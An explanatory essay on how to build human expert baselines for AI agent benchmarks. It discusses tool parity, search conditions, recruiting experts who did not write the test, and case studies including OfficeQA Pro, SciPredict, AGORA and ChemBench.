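# Human Expert Baselines for AI Agent Benchmarks When Experts and Models Can Use the Same Tools

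## What a human expert baseline is and what "the same tools" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models consist of questions that a model answers in one go, using what it learned in training. An agent here means a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a web search or a code interpreter (a program that runs the code the model writes). An agent benchmark sets tasks that take several steps and usually require tools. The scaffold is the software around the model that passes on instructions, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Some developers, including Anthropic, also call it a "harness".

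*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains 168 biology literature questions like this one, which uses an invented gene and experiment: "Researchers deleted the gene *HTS7* from a heat-tolerant strain of baker's yeast. What percentage of the cells survived ten minutes at 50 °C?" Each question requires the solver to find one particular research paper and read its full text. The biologists who wrote the questions were instructed to make sure that no other source would give the answer.

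A grader compares the agent's answer to such a question with the benchmark's answer key, which might give 18%. Other tasks require the agent to get something done, so the grader checks the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Either way, the results are usually combined into one number, the share of tasks the agent got right.

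An agent's score of 62% means very little on its own, because it depends on how hard the questions chosen by the benchmark's makers are. LABBench2 covers much the same abilities as its predecessor, LAB-Bench, in a harder and more realistic form. On the kinds of task that both contain, the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. The score also depends on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, make the same complaint about safety tests, where a score of 60% alone leaves it unclear how much risk a model poses.

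A human expert baseline is the score that a group of qualified people reach on a benchmark, used as a reference level for judging an agent's score. The people who take the test for this purpose are called baseliners. An agent's score of 62% looks strong if yeast biologists average 45% on the same test, but weak if they average 90%. Such baselines are still rare for agent benchmarks, according to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can build AI agents.

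### Four uses of a baseline

Some benchmark makers only want to check that people can solve their tasks, because a model's failure is not evidence about its ability if the question or the answer key is wrong. If three yeast biologists search independently and all answer 31%, the key's answer of 18% is worth rechecking. The best available solvers are the right people for this check, and their average score hardly matters, since one honest success shows that a task can be solved. They need not be experts if the task requires no special knowledge. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of its environments. This doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all efficiently. The benchmark's score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human reference, and OpenAI's *How two settings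 tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

Comparing a model with a profession requires a different group. To support a claim such as "the agent answers as well as a working molecular biologist", the baseliners have to be typical of molecular biologists, and there have to be enough of them to show how much they differ from one another. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for instance, used biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the word "expert" is open to wide interpretation and can include people whose expertise lies elsewhere. A specialist in bird viruses may be little better than a student on the yeast question. The right group also changes with the claim. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want to compare AI systems with human cognition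 in general, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Models can score higher than a human expert baseline. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a literature tool for biology agents, calls the human experts on LAB-Bench a "reference ceiling", but that label fits only while models score lower. The experts averaged 73.2% over four sets of tasks. Laurent and colleagues note that models have since passed the human level on LAB-Bench's questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, though they add that the human scores on that set come with caveats.

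AI companies also use expert scores to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several thresholds based on these scores. For one biology test, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the questions. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, which about four in five of them did not exceed, as an "indicative threshold". The threshold was 54%, and the model scored 41.36%. On a second test, about troubleshooting laboratory procedures that are not available online, the model scored 48.44%, above the 36.4% threshold set from 12 experts' scores.

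Suitable baseliners for this purpose have the skills that the feared misuse would require, which in biology often means laboratory experience more than academic standing. If the experts have too little time or poor tools, their score will be too low and, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the model will look more dangerous than it is. A threshold that is too high makes the model look less dangerous than it is, which is the worse mistake for a safety test.

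The most ambitious use of a baseline is to judge whether an agent could take over a piece of work. The natural comparison is with people who do that work for a living, using their usual tools and working at their usual pace. Speed matters as well as accuracy. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours, even if both get it right. They also argue that tests of separate abilities cannot replace trials of the whole workflow in which a company plans to deploy a system, and that such trials are a better guide to economic effects. For example, a biologist looks up the yeast survival rate as part of a larger task, such as deciding which strain to order, and a benchmark made of isolated questions doesn't test the larger task.

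### Closed-book and open-book conditions

All four uses depend on what the experts and the model could look up. Retrieval access is the ability to look things up during the test, on the open web or in a fixed set of documents. As in school exams, working with it is called open-book and working without it is called closed-book. The experts and the model can each work either way, so there are four possible comparisons.

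| | Model closed-book | Model open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Expert closed-book | Does the model carry more of the field in memory than an expert does? | Does a model with references beat an expert without them? |
| Expert open-book | Does the model already know what an expert would have to look up? | Which of them finds and uses the information better? |

If neither side can search, the result on the yeast question depends mostly on whether the biologist happened to read the paper and whether it happened to be in the model's training data. If only the model can search, it will probably win, but the result reflects the value of a search engine as much as the model's ability. Letting only the expert search is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether a model running offline could replace a library, even though it seems unfair to the model. Only the case where both can search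 resembles ordinary research work, and what follows is mainly about that case. Scores from all four cases together would also show how much each side gains from searching.

Search can also change what a benchmark measures, even if its name and questions stay the same. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can look the events up, the test measures only its ability to search.

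Researchers can easily compare experts and models that had different tools by accident, because human baselines cost money and old ones get reused while models acquire new tools. *EMBL AI Librarian* takes its human scores from the original LAB-Bench. Those scores cover the full question set, while its own results cover only the roughly 80% of questions that are public. Readers of such a comparison have to go back to the older work to learn what the experts were allowed to consult.

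### One question and several tools

The term "open-book" still covers very different situations. Without any references, a biologist answering the yeast question can reason that the gene presumably contributes to the strain's heat tolerance, so deleting it should kill many cells. That reasoning supports an answer like "well under half", but not the specific figure of 18%.

She types the gene and the strain into a general search engine and finds a few papers within minutes. The abstract of the right one mentions only "reduced survival", so she has to open the full text, perhaps through her university's subscription, and read the number off a bar chart. She could also use a specialist database of yeast genes. Its entry for *HTS7* lists every experiment that curators have linked to the gene, so she can tell which paper she needs, but the entry may record only "heat sensitivity: increased". The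 database is the fastest way if she uses it every week, but she may spend half an hour working out its search form if she has never seen it.

An agent with the same search engine as a human expert can send dozens of queries in the time the expert needs for one, and it doesn't get bored reading through the results. But it may lack a subscription to get past a journal's paywall, or its scaffold may convert a paper to plain text and leave out the charts. A database could be very easy for the agent to use if it has a programming interface, or nearly unusable if it relies entirely on drop-down menus.

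Test results show that these tools are not interchangeable. Laurent and colleagues ran current models with and without web search and code execution. The tools helped a great deal on literature questions. Even with tools, the hardest questions in the benchmark still included those that required a specific record from a specialist database and those about figures in papers that the model first had to find. In *EMBL AI Librarian*, two models scored 2.3 and 1.3 points lower on database lookups with retrieved literature than without it.

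### What "the same tools" can mean

Burnell and colleagues ask that baseliners get at least the same tools as the AI systems. This is a sensible minimum, but "the same tools" has at least three meanings, and each leads to a different test setup.

"The same tools" can mean the same interface. If the agent's search tool returns ten text snippets and no pictures, so does the biologist's. Neither side has extra features, but the biologist works worse than she would with her usual tools, so her score understates what biologists can do. McCaslin and colleagues observe that test designers build these evaluations primarily for models, and that people may need a version with a friendlier interface.

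An identical interface can also hold back the model. ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, whereas a human player remembers her recent thinking without help. The second scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, which accounts for the jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on two settings of this kind. With no change to the model itself, the gap to OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester shrank from about 35 points to about 10. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is the underlying ability.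 The way a tester administers a task to people and to machines can make performance differ from competence.

"The same tools" can also mean the same information. The biologist and the agent can use the same papers and databases, each through whatever interface suits them. This avoids the awkward interface, but someone has to check what each can access. One may be able to open a paywalled paper that the other can't. A person with normal sight can read a number that appears only in a chart, but the agent may not be able to, depending on its scaffold.

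"The same tools" can also mean tools that are equally useful to each side. This meaning is closest to how people and agents actually work, but it is the hardest to establish because there is no common scale for usefulness. In one further set-up, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Giving each tester a code interpreter would have made the equipment identical, but it would have been useless to most members of the public.

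Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cautions that very good tools may mask differences between models, and the same should hold for differences between models and people. If the search tool always returned the right paper with the right sentence on top, the biologist and the agent would both answer 18%, and the question would no longer distinguish between them. For all these reasons, tool parity, the extent to which experts and agents have the same tools, is a matter of degree.

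Access conditions, meaning which tools participants may use and whether these include AI assistants, are one of several choices that affect a published baseline. Researchers also decide whom to recruit, how much to pay them, how much time and how many attempts to allow, how to grade the answers, and whether to report the average, the best result or a percentile. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning had no agreed framework for such studies, and practice still varies a good deal. For *AppSci-Bench*, two people who had not written the task attempted each one, with a soft limit of four hours and an AI coding assistant, and their work was graded the same way as the agent's. The agent fell short of the better human attempt on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. Using the average of the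 two attempts as the baseline, rather than the better one, would lower it on every task where their scores differed.

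## Recruiting experts who did not build the test

The easiest baseliners to recruit are the people who wrote the questions, because they know the subject, are already under contract, and don't need the task explained. But their scores are a poor guide to how hard the test is for anyone else. The biologist who wrote the yeast question knows that the answer is 18%. Even if she has forgotten the number, she knows which paper contains it and that it is in a bar chart rather than the abstract, all of which an agent has to find out.

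A question author also knows how such questions mislead people. To make a question hard, she may pick a paper that reports two similar experiments, so that a hurried solver copies the wrong number. After writing twenty of these, she checks for the second experiment out of habit. LABBench2 required each question to have only one source for its answer, so an author who finds a matching paper knows she can stop searching, while an outsider may spend another twenty minutes checking for a better one.

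Reviewers are hardly more suitable. They have seen the question with its answer key and agreed with the author on what the question means. Suppose "survived" could mean either that the cells were alive after ten minutes or that they could still form colonies the next day. The author and the reviewer both take the first reading without noticing the second. An outsider might take the second, answer 11% and be marked wrong. Her answer would show that the question needs rewording, and a group of insiders would probably never give it.

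### Degrees of independence

Independence from the test is a matter of degree. This table ranks baseliners from the least independent to the most.

| Baseliner | What she knows before she starts |
|---|---|
| Author answering her own questions | The answer, the source and the intended reading |
| Reviewer answering questions she checked | The same, unless she has forgotten |
| Contributor answering other people's questions | The kind of source, the style of the traps and the conventions of the answer key |
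| Outsider who has seen sample questions | The format and some of the style |
| Outsider who has never seen the benchmark | Only the instructions |

Published descriptions often don't give enough detail to place a baseliner in this ranking. *AppSci-Bench*, for example, used people who had not written the task they attempted, but they could still have written or reviewed other tasks in the benchmark.

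Complete independence also has a drawback, because an outsider may know the right answer but lose the point by giving it in the wrong unit. A few unscored practice questions would prevent many of these mistakes. The practice would also make her situation more like the agent's, since developers write instructions for their agents and can adjust a scaffold after watching it fail on public examples.

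### OfficeQA Pro: contributors as baseliners

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people who had helped to build the test. The benchmark comes from the software company Databricks and draws on the US Treasury Bulletins, about 89,000 pages of financial reports spanning nearly a century. To answer one question, the solver must collect income tax receipts for the fiscal years 1929 to 1942 and fit a straight line to them. Databricks wrote the first questions itself and produced the rest with two data annotation firms.

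The three baseliners were annotators who had helped create questions and answers and were broadly familiar with the documents. None answered a question they had written or reviewed. They worked on 30 randomly chosen questions under two conditions. First they got a link to an online archive of all the bulletins, with a basic keyword search. Afterwards they got the exact pages each question required (oracle retrieval) and could search the web for any outside figures. They received the same instructions as the agents. Databricks did not tell them the benchmark's name, because they could have looked up its public questions and answers.

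Three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered the same 30 questions. They worked from either the original PDFs or structured text converted from them by Databricks' software. The table gives the averages, counting only exact answers as correct.

| | Full archive: correct | Full archive: minutes per question | Right pages given: correct | Right pages given: minutes per question |
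|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, PDF | 34.6% | 31.4 | 51.1% | 19.2 |
| Three agents, PDF | 50.0% | 15.4 | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Three agents, converted text | 56.7% | 3.5 | 72.2% | 2.1 |

The agents were more accurate and faster in every condition. Search explains only some of the annotators' errors, since they still got about half the answers wrong when given the right pages. Most often they picked a slightly different figure from the one in the question, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong unit and made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents never made such typing errors, but they often misread the PDFs and sometimes refused to answer.

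The annotators' familiarity with the test probably raised their scores. They knew how the bulletins are laid out, and they had practised turning tables into questions with a single correct answer. Their training had also covered common ambiguities, such as the difference between fiscal and calendar years. Outsiders of equal ability would probably have scored below 34.6% with the full archive and needed more than half an hour per question. This bias can't explain the agents' lead, and the lead over outsiders may well be larger. If the annotators had won, nobody could have told how much of their advantage came from helping to build the test.

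Another weakness of the comparison is that the three people may not do this kind of work professionally. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe them as annotators, not financial analysts, and judge that a numerically literate college graduate with the right background reading should be able to solve the questions. An economist who uses Treasury statistics every week might do much better. The result therefore supports the claim that agents beat three annotators who knew the material, but it doesn't establish that agents beat people who do such work for a living. The sample of three people and 30 questions is also small.

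The order of the two conditions also matters. Databricks sensibly ran the full-archive condition first, so that the annotators would not see the right pages before they had to search for them. But the annotators had therefore already worked on each question once when they received the pages, so the rise from 34.6% to 51.1% combines the benefit of having the right pages with the benefit of a second attempt. The agents' rise from 50.0% to 71.1% with PDFs does not have this problem if each run starts afresh.

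The agents' average of 34.1% on the main benchmark is not directly comparable with the annotators' 34.6%, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The main benchmark contains only the 133 questions that at least one of two earlier agents failed. The 30 questions for the human comparison came from a larger set of 246, which also includes the 113 that both earlier agents solved. Using the larger set was fairer to the agents, because nobody had selected its questions for being hard for them.

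### SciPredict: a separate group of experts

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) recruited one group of experts to write the questions and a separate group to answer them. Its 405 questions, from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, each describe a real experiment and ask for the outcome. One asks how three copper catalysts compare in breaking down hydrogen peroxide at 0 °C and at 36 °C. All the experiments come from papers published after March 31, 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results in training.

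The baseliners had better formal qualifications than the question writers. Doctorates were held by 74.4% of baseliners and 54.5% of writers; another 17.9% of baseliners had master's degrees and 7.7% had bachelor's degrees. Sehwag and colleagues assigned questions to baseliners by subfield. For each question, baseliners predicted the outcome, explained their prediction and rated their confidence. They then answered again after reading background material that the question writers had compiled.

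The experts answered 82 of 405 questions correctly (20.25%) without the background material and 85 (20.99%) with it. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26% without the material and gained about three percentage points on average from it. The models had no web search, because they could have used it to find the published results, so SciPredict is a closed-book test for them.

The experts may have gained so little because they already knew the background. They may also have been reluctant to change their answers, since each had committed to one before the material arrived and people don't readily give up an answer they have just defended. In one response that Sehwag and colleagues reproduce, a physicist gives the same number before and after receiving the material, with almost the same reasoning. Giving the material to half of the experts from the start would have distinguished between the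 two explanations.

The experts scored 20%, but their feasibility ratings are evidence that they understood their field. Sehwag and colleagues asked them to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts got about 5% right where they thought prediction impossible and about 80% right where they thought it very feasible, so they could tell which questions were answerable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

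The comparison is less straightforward when the results are broken down by field. The table compares the experts with Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when neither the experts nor the models had the background material.

| | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 23.2% | 24.5% |
| Physics | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Chemistry | 8.8% | 26.1% |
| All questions | 20.3% | 25.3% |

Almost all of the model's lead comes from chemistry. If chemistry has the same mix of question formats as the whole test, someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got all the others wrong would score between 10% and 13%. The chemists scored no higher. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that chemistry is the hardest of the three fields, and several models did score lower there. But Gemini 3 Pro didn't score lower in chemistry, so the choice of chemists may also have contributed to the gap.

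Sehwag and colleagues write that the baseliners answered questions within their area of active research, but the matching looks looser in their own list of who answered what. The list includes zoology among the specialities of people who answered questions on optics and quantum physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" among those for catalysis. Some of these people may have had a second speciality that the list omits. The published percentages are also consistent with a group of only 39 people, in which 7 physicists covered nine subfields of physics. Yet the physicists performed as well as the best model, so loose matching of experts to questions can't fully explain the chemists' result.

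SciPredict's cut-off date keeps the results out of the models' training data, but a specialist who follows her subfield may still have read the paper that a question comes from. The low scores suggest that this rarely happened. On an easier test it could raise the baseline unnoticed, so it is worth asking baseliners afterwards whether they recognised the source.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert baseline needs entry criteria that someone else could check. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) set unusually precise criteria for the psychiatrists who graded its conversations. They needed current board certification, at least two years of practice since certification and at least ten hours a week with patients. They also had to have played no part in developing the AI system and to have published nothing on AI in psychiatry within the previous 24 months.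 Although these psychiatrists did not take a test, similar criteria would work for baseliners.

Each criterion excludes a different kind of unsuitable person. A degree or certificate shows that someone once learned the subject. The required years of practice exclude recent graduates, and the minimum of weekly patient hours excludes people who have moved into management. The two rules about AI are meant to keep the experts independent, because a psychiatrist who has written about AI may have firm expectations of what such a system can do and may recognise its style.

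Researchers also need to verify what people claim about themselves. They usually do this by reading CVs, and *ABC-Bench* checked them against its entry criteria. A CV shows where someone worked but not how well. A screening test, in which candidates answer a few sample questions before they join, measures skill directly, but it can also change the baseline. Suppose half of the yeast biologists who apply would score 60% on the benchmark and the other half 30%. The baseline is 45% if all of them take part, but 60% if a screening test admits only the stronger half. A screened group can show how well good specialists do, but its average should not be used as the typical biologist's score.

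Matching experts to subfields raises the baseline too, since a specialist in bird viruses no longer has to answer the yeast question. It also narrows the claim the baseline can support, because each specialist answers only the questions in her own area. A model that scores below the matched specialists as a group may still do better than any one of them would on the whole test. Someone choosing between an agent and a single employee who handles all kinds of biology questions needs to know how generalists score.

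Preparation can partly make up for a poor match between expert and task. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgement in planning experiments, used 24 baseliners with research experience directly related to their tasks. It also paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. During that time they saw only a high-level summary of the problem, so they could refresh their knowledge without learning much about the test itself. The resulting baseline reflects specialists who have just read up on the subject, which is a higher standard than specialists who have not prepared.

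Where researchers recruit also affects what kind of expert they get. The baseliners for *TasteVal* had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Such people set a demanding standard, but they aren't typical of AI researchers. *ABC-Bench* used Upwork, a freelance site where researchers can quickly hire people with unusual combinations of skills. But freelancers may differ from people with full-time laboratory jobs, who have less time to spare and possibly more recent practice. Some freelancers also regularly write or check questions for AI companies. Even if they have never seen a particular benchmark, they may know the usual traps, which would make them less independent than they appear.

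Recruiting through one network can also shape a group unintentionally. In SciPredict, 17.9% of the baseliners came from Argentina, more than from the United Kingdom. That probably reflects the recruiters' contacts more than the global distribution of scientists. It may not have affected the scores, but the group is not a random sample of scientists. Recruiting through several channels and comparing the scores of each channel's recruits would show whether the channel matters.

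Readers can judge all this only if researchers report it. McCaslin and colleagues would require safety reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Reports with an "expert" baseline would also have to give the field of expertise and the level of education or professional experience. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for more rigour and transparency and offer a reporting checklist. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), reviewed 113 human baselines and found shortcomings in their methods. Reporting is also poor in related studies in which people judge long texts written by models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which includes a manual review of 284 papers, found that researchers often leave out important details, including who gave the judgments.

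### Specialists or educated adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a representative sample of educated adults, a much broader reference group than any of these benchmarks used. It suits their aim of measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, which they relate to the full range of human mental abilities. They require some education because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire only through schooling and experience.

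The adults would take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions. For each of ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and attention, researchers would calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on every ability, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full extent of human ability, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result.

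Researchers can check a representative sample of a country's adults against census data, so a percentile in that sample has a clear meaning. No comparable record covers all molecular biologists, so a percentile among 20 biologists from one freelance site describes those 20 people and perhaps others like them. Licensed professions are easier to sample, since researchers could in principle draw psychiatrists at random from a certification board's list. For research fields, a list of people who have recently published papers might be a workable substitute.

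However, the general public is an uninformative reference group for a specialist test. Most adults would get almost nothing right on questions like the yeast one, even with a search engine, because they wouldn't recognise the right paper or know how to read its charts. Suppose 95 of 100 adults score zero and a model answers 4% of questions correctly. The model outperforms at least 95% of the sample, yet no biologist would find it useful. Experts' scores are spread over the range where useful models score, so comparing a model with experts can show whether it is mediocre or good.

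Educated adults are a suitable baseline for claims about general intelligence, and specialists are suitable for claims about particular work or skills. Some benchmarks fall between the two. The questions in *OfficeQA Pro* require arithmetic, patience and some financial vocabulary, so graduates would be a better baseline than the general public or professors of economics. A company that wants an agent to search its archives would learn most from testing the employees who search them now, as long as none of them wrote the questions.

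## Giving experts search and software tools

After recruiting experts, researchers have to decide what software to allow. The table uses the yeast question to illustrate three levels of tool parity, which roughly match the three meanings of "the same tools".

| Level | What the expert sees | What the agent sees | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical interface | A box for queries and ten plain-text snippets in reply | The same box and snippets | Practice with the interface, reading speed, memory |
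| Matched environment | A fixed set of papers in an ordinary editor, with the agent's search program behind the search box | The same papers as files, which it searches by typing commands | How each side reads, and any extra programs one side has |
| Customary tools | Her own browser, her university's subscriptions and the yeast gene database | The search tool and code interpreter in its scaffold | Which sources each can open and which software each can use |

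### An identical interface

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al., 2026) gave people and agents nearly identical interfaces. Its 870 tasks require finding data on websites and analysing it, for instance calculating average illness figures from a US health agency's data and posting the result on a forum. Six people with data-science experience used the same browsing environment, websites and tools as the agents, after one warm-up task. They succeeded about 90% of the time, while the best agent, which ran GPT-5.1 in a scaffold called Browser Use, succeeded 22.2% of the time. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the size of the gap is out of date.

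People saw each page as a browser normally displays it, while agents visiting the same pages received screenshots, the page's code, a list of its elements, or some combination. Browser Use's standard method of finding links often missed important ones, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it. In one failed attempt, an agent kept trying to set a search field to "Abstract", but the website never registered the change. A failure like this shows that the agent has trouble operating a web page, but it is little evidence of how well the agent can analyse data.

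A person and an agent see even a plain text window differently. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares the two on 84 tasks in programs that run in a terminal, a window that displays only text. The person watches the screen continuously, whereas the agent receives separate snapshots of it. The snapshots' format seems to matter little, since the agent had similar success rates with four text versions. It completed fewer tasks with images, but the evaluator was also different in that version, so the images may not be the cause.

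Researchers can also give experts and agents an identical interface by having the agent use software made for people. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) reports a test of this on tasks from four competitions. Google's Gemini Flash models carried out the same operations either through a graphical interface, with windows and buttons, or through text commands. The scores were within four points of each other, and were higher with the graphical interface in two of the four competitions. If this holds for other models and tasks, a biologist could keep using her familiar software without putting the agent at much of a disadvantage.

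Other choices of interface affect agents much more. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. The model scored 44.9% with a catalogue of 60 purpose-built tools, and 67.2% when it could also type commands into Bash, a standard program for controlling a computer through text. GPT-5.5 improved by almost as much. If human experts scored 55% on these tasks, Claude would be ten points below them without Bash and twelve points above them with it. Researchers who give both the experts and the agent the poorer set of tools have kept the tools identical, but they have measured the agent well below its best.

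### The same documents in a more comfortable program

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a matched environment with questions about large archives of workplace documents. The benchmark has 362 questions and 9,664 documents across eight fields, such as law, finance and health. One question requires finding the annual rate of change in Chinese universities' income per technology-transfer deal. The solver has to pick out the right statistical yearbooks, divide income by the number of deals for each year, fit a line to the logarithms of the results and convert its slope into an annual rate, which is −9.710%.

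The agents worked offline in a folder of plain-text files, which Guo and colleagues had converted from the original reports and tables. They searched the files from the command line with a program called ripgrep, and they could also run Python code. The human annotators opened the same files in VS Code, a text editor whose search box also uses ripgrep. The annotators did not see the answers or reference solutions, and none of them worked on a question they had helped create.

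Guo and colleagues drew 40 questions for this comparison, five from each of eight fields. The draw was random, except that each model's accuracy on the 40 had to be close to its accuracy on the full benchmark, and the models had to rank in the same order. This prevents an unusually hard or easy sample from distorting the comparison. The annotators got 33 of the 40 right (82.5%), and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 24 (60.0%). The model didn't beat the annotators in any field. The annotators' lead came mostly from finance, where they answered all five questions correctly and the model answered two, and from business and education, where they were two questions ahead.

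The annotators were graduate researchers, not certified professionals in the eight fields. Guo and colleagues infer that the questions require careful navigation, reconciling figures across files, and arithmetic, but no specialist knowledge. The 82.5% is therefore a baseline for well-educated people with a good search tool. A working financial analyst might score higher, or at least finish faster.

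After the test, Guo and colleagues had the same annotators audit the answer key by working through all 40 questions again, following the reference solutions. The annotators confirmed every answer, including those to the seven questions they had got wrong, so those seven were probably the annotators' own mistakes. The audit is good at catching errors of calculation or copying but weaker on ambiguity. Someone who follows a reference solution adopts its reading of the question, so she may not notice that another reading was equally reasonable. A fresh reviewer who saw the seven questions and the annotators' wrong answers, but not the reference solutions, would have been more likely to notice.

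The two environments also didn't fully match. The agents had Python with a full set of libraries for statistics and tables, while the annotators had only the documents and the editor's search. If they literally had nothing else, they would have had to fit a line to logarithms without a calculator. They also had to read tables as converted text, without the original page layout. Both differences favour the agents, which makes the annotators' lead more impressive.

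The way questions were filtered also favours the annotators. Before the final selection, Guo and colleagues removed every question that three models had all answered correctly, but they did not remove questions that people found easy. Two other models later solved 92% and 95% of a sample of the removed questions, which suggests that agents in general found them easy. The annotators' lead therefore applies to archive questions that at least one good model gets wrong, and it would probably be smaller on an unfiltered set.

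Guo and colleagues also ran the agents in a deliberately minimal scaffold that gave them little more than a command line. On a separate set of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 rose from 54.8% in this scaffold to 68.3% in a richer one called OpenHands, while a small Qwen model fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not part of this comparison, so we don't know how close its 60.0% is to the best it could do. The annotators beat the agents in the minimal scaffold, and a better-equipped agent could have come closer to the annotators' score.

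*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which people and agents used the same keyword search engine and the people also had a PDF viewer.

### Customary tools

In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) introduced ChemBench, a benchmark of 2,788 chemistry questions. To make the test more realistic, they let chemists use some of their usual tools. Nineteen volunteers answered a subset of 236 questions on a purpose-built website. The group was junior by the standards of other benchmarks. Of the sixteen who described their background, thirteen were doctoral students with a master's degree, two were beyond their first postdoctoral position and one had a bachelor's degree.

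Mirza and colleagues divided the 236 questions into two parts. In one part, the chemists could use tools such as web search and ChemDraw, the standard program for drawing molecules, but could not consult a language model or another person. They answered the other part without tools. In the main result, which averages over both parts, OpenAI's o1-preview answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best chemist, and many other models beat the average chemist. The model scores are out of date, since o1-preview dates from 2024, but the human baseline is still useful because few other studies let experts choose their own tools.

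The chemists' average mixes closed-book and open-book answers, so it doesn't measure performance under either condition. Comparing the two parts wouldn't show how much the tools helped, because the parts contain different questions. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign chemists to answer each question with or without tools. The mixture also makes individual results hard to interpret. On questions from a German certification exam about restrictions on chemicals, the chemists got 3% right and GPT-4 got 71%. A score of 3% is unsurprising for people reciting regulations from memory, but it would be very poor for people who can look them up in a browser.

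For questions that depended on specific facts, the chemists consulted specialist databases such as PubChem, which covers chemical compounds, and Gestis, which covers hazardous substances. The models did poorly on these questions, including PaperQA2, an agent that can search the scientific literature. Mirza and colleagues think PaperQA2 struggled because the facts are easier to find in databases than in papers. Only the chemists could use the databases, so an agent with access to PubChem and Gestis would have made the comparison fairer.

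The question format also differed, with chemists seeing drawings of molecules and models getting SMILES strings, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. One type of question asked how many signals a molecule would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which depends on how many of its atoms are in equivalent positions. The solvent *p*-xylene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a small carbon group at each of two opposite ends. In a drawing, a chemist sees at once that the two halves mirror each other. The SMILES string is "Cc1ccc(C)cc1", and the reader has to reconstruct the ring before noticing any symmetry. Even o1-preview got only 22% of these questions right, but the score doesn't show whether the models were bad at the chemistry or merely bad at reconstructing molecules from text.

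Each side got the format that suited it, drawings for chemists and text strings for most language models of the time, but the comparison was still uneven. Mirza and colleagues could have checked how much the format mattered by showing some chemists the strings, or by giving the drawings to models that accept images.

### When experts lose their usual tools

Researchers sometimes forbid search because the answers are online. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, did so when comparing AI systems with 21 practising doctors from the US and the UK. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The solver starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full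 case file and replies with the findings. If the solver orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't give the solver a hint.

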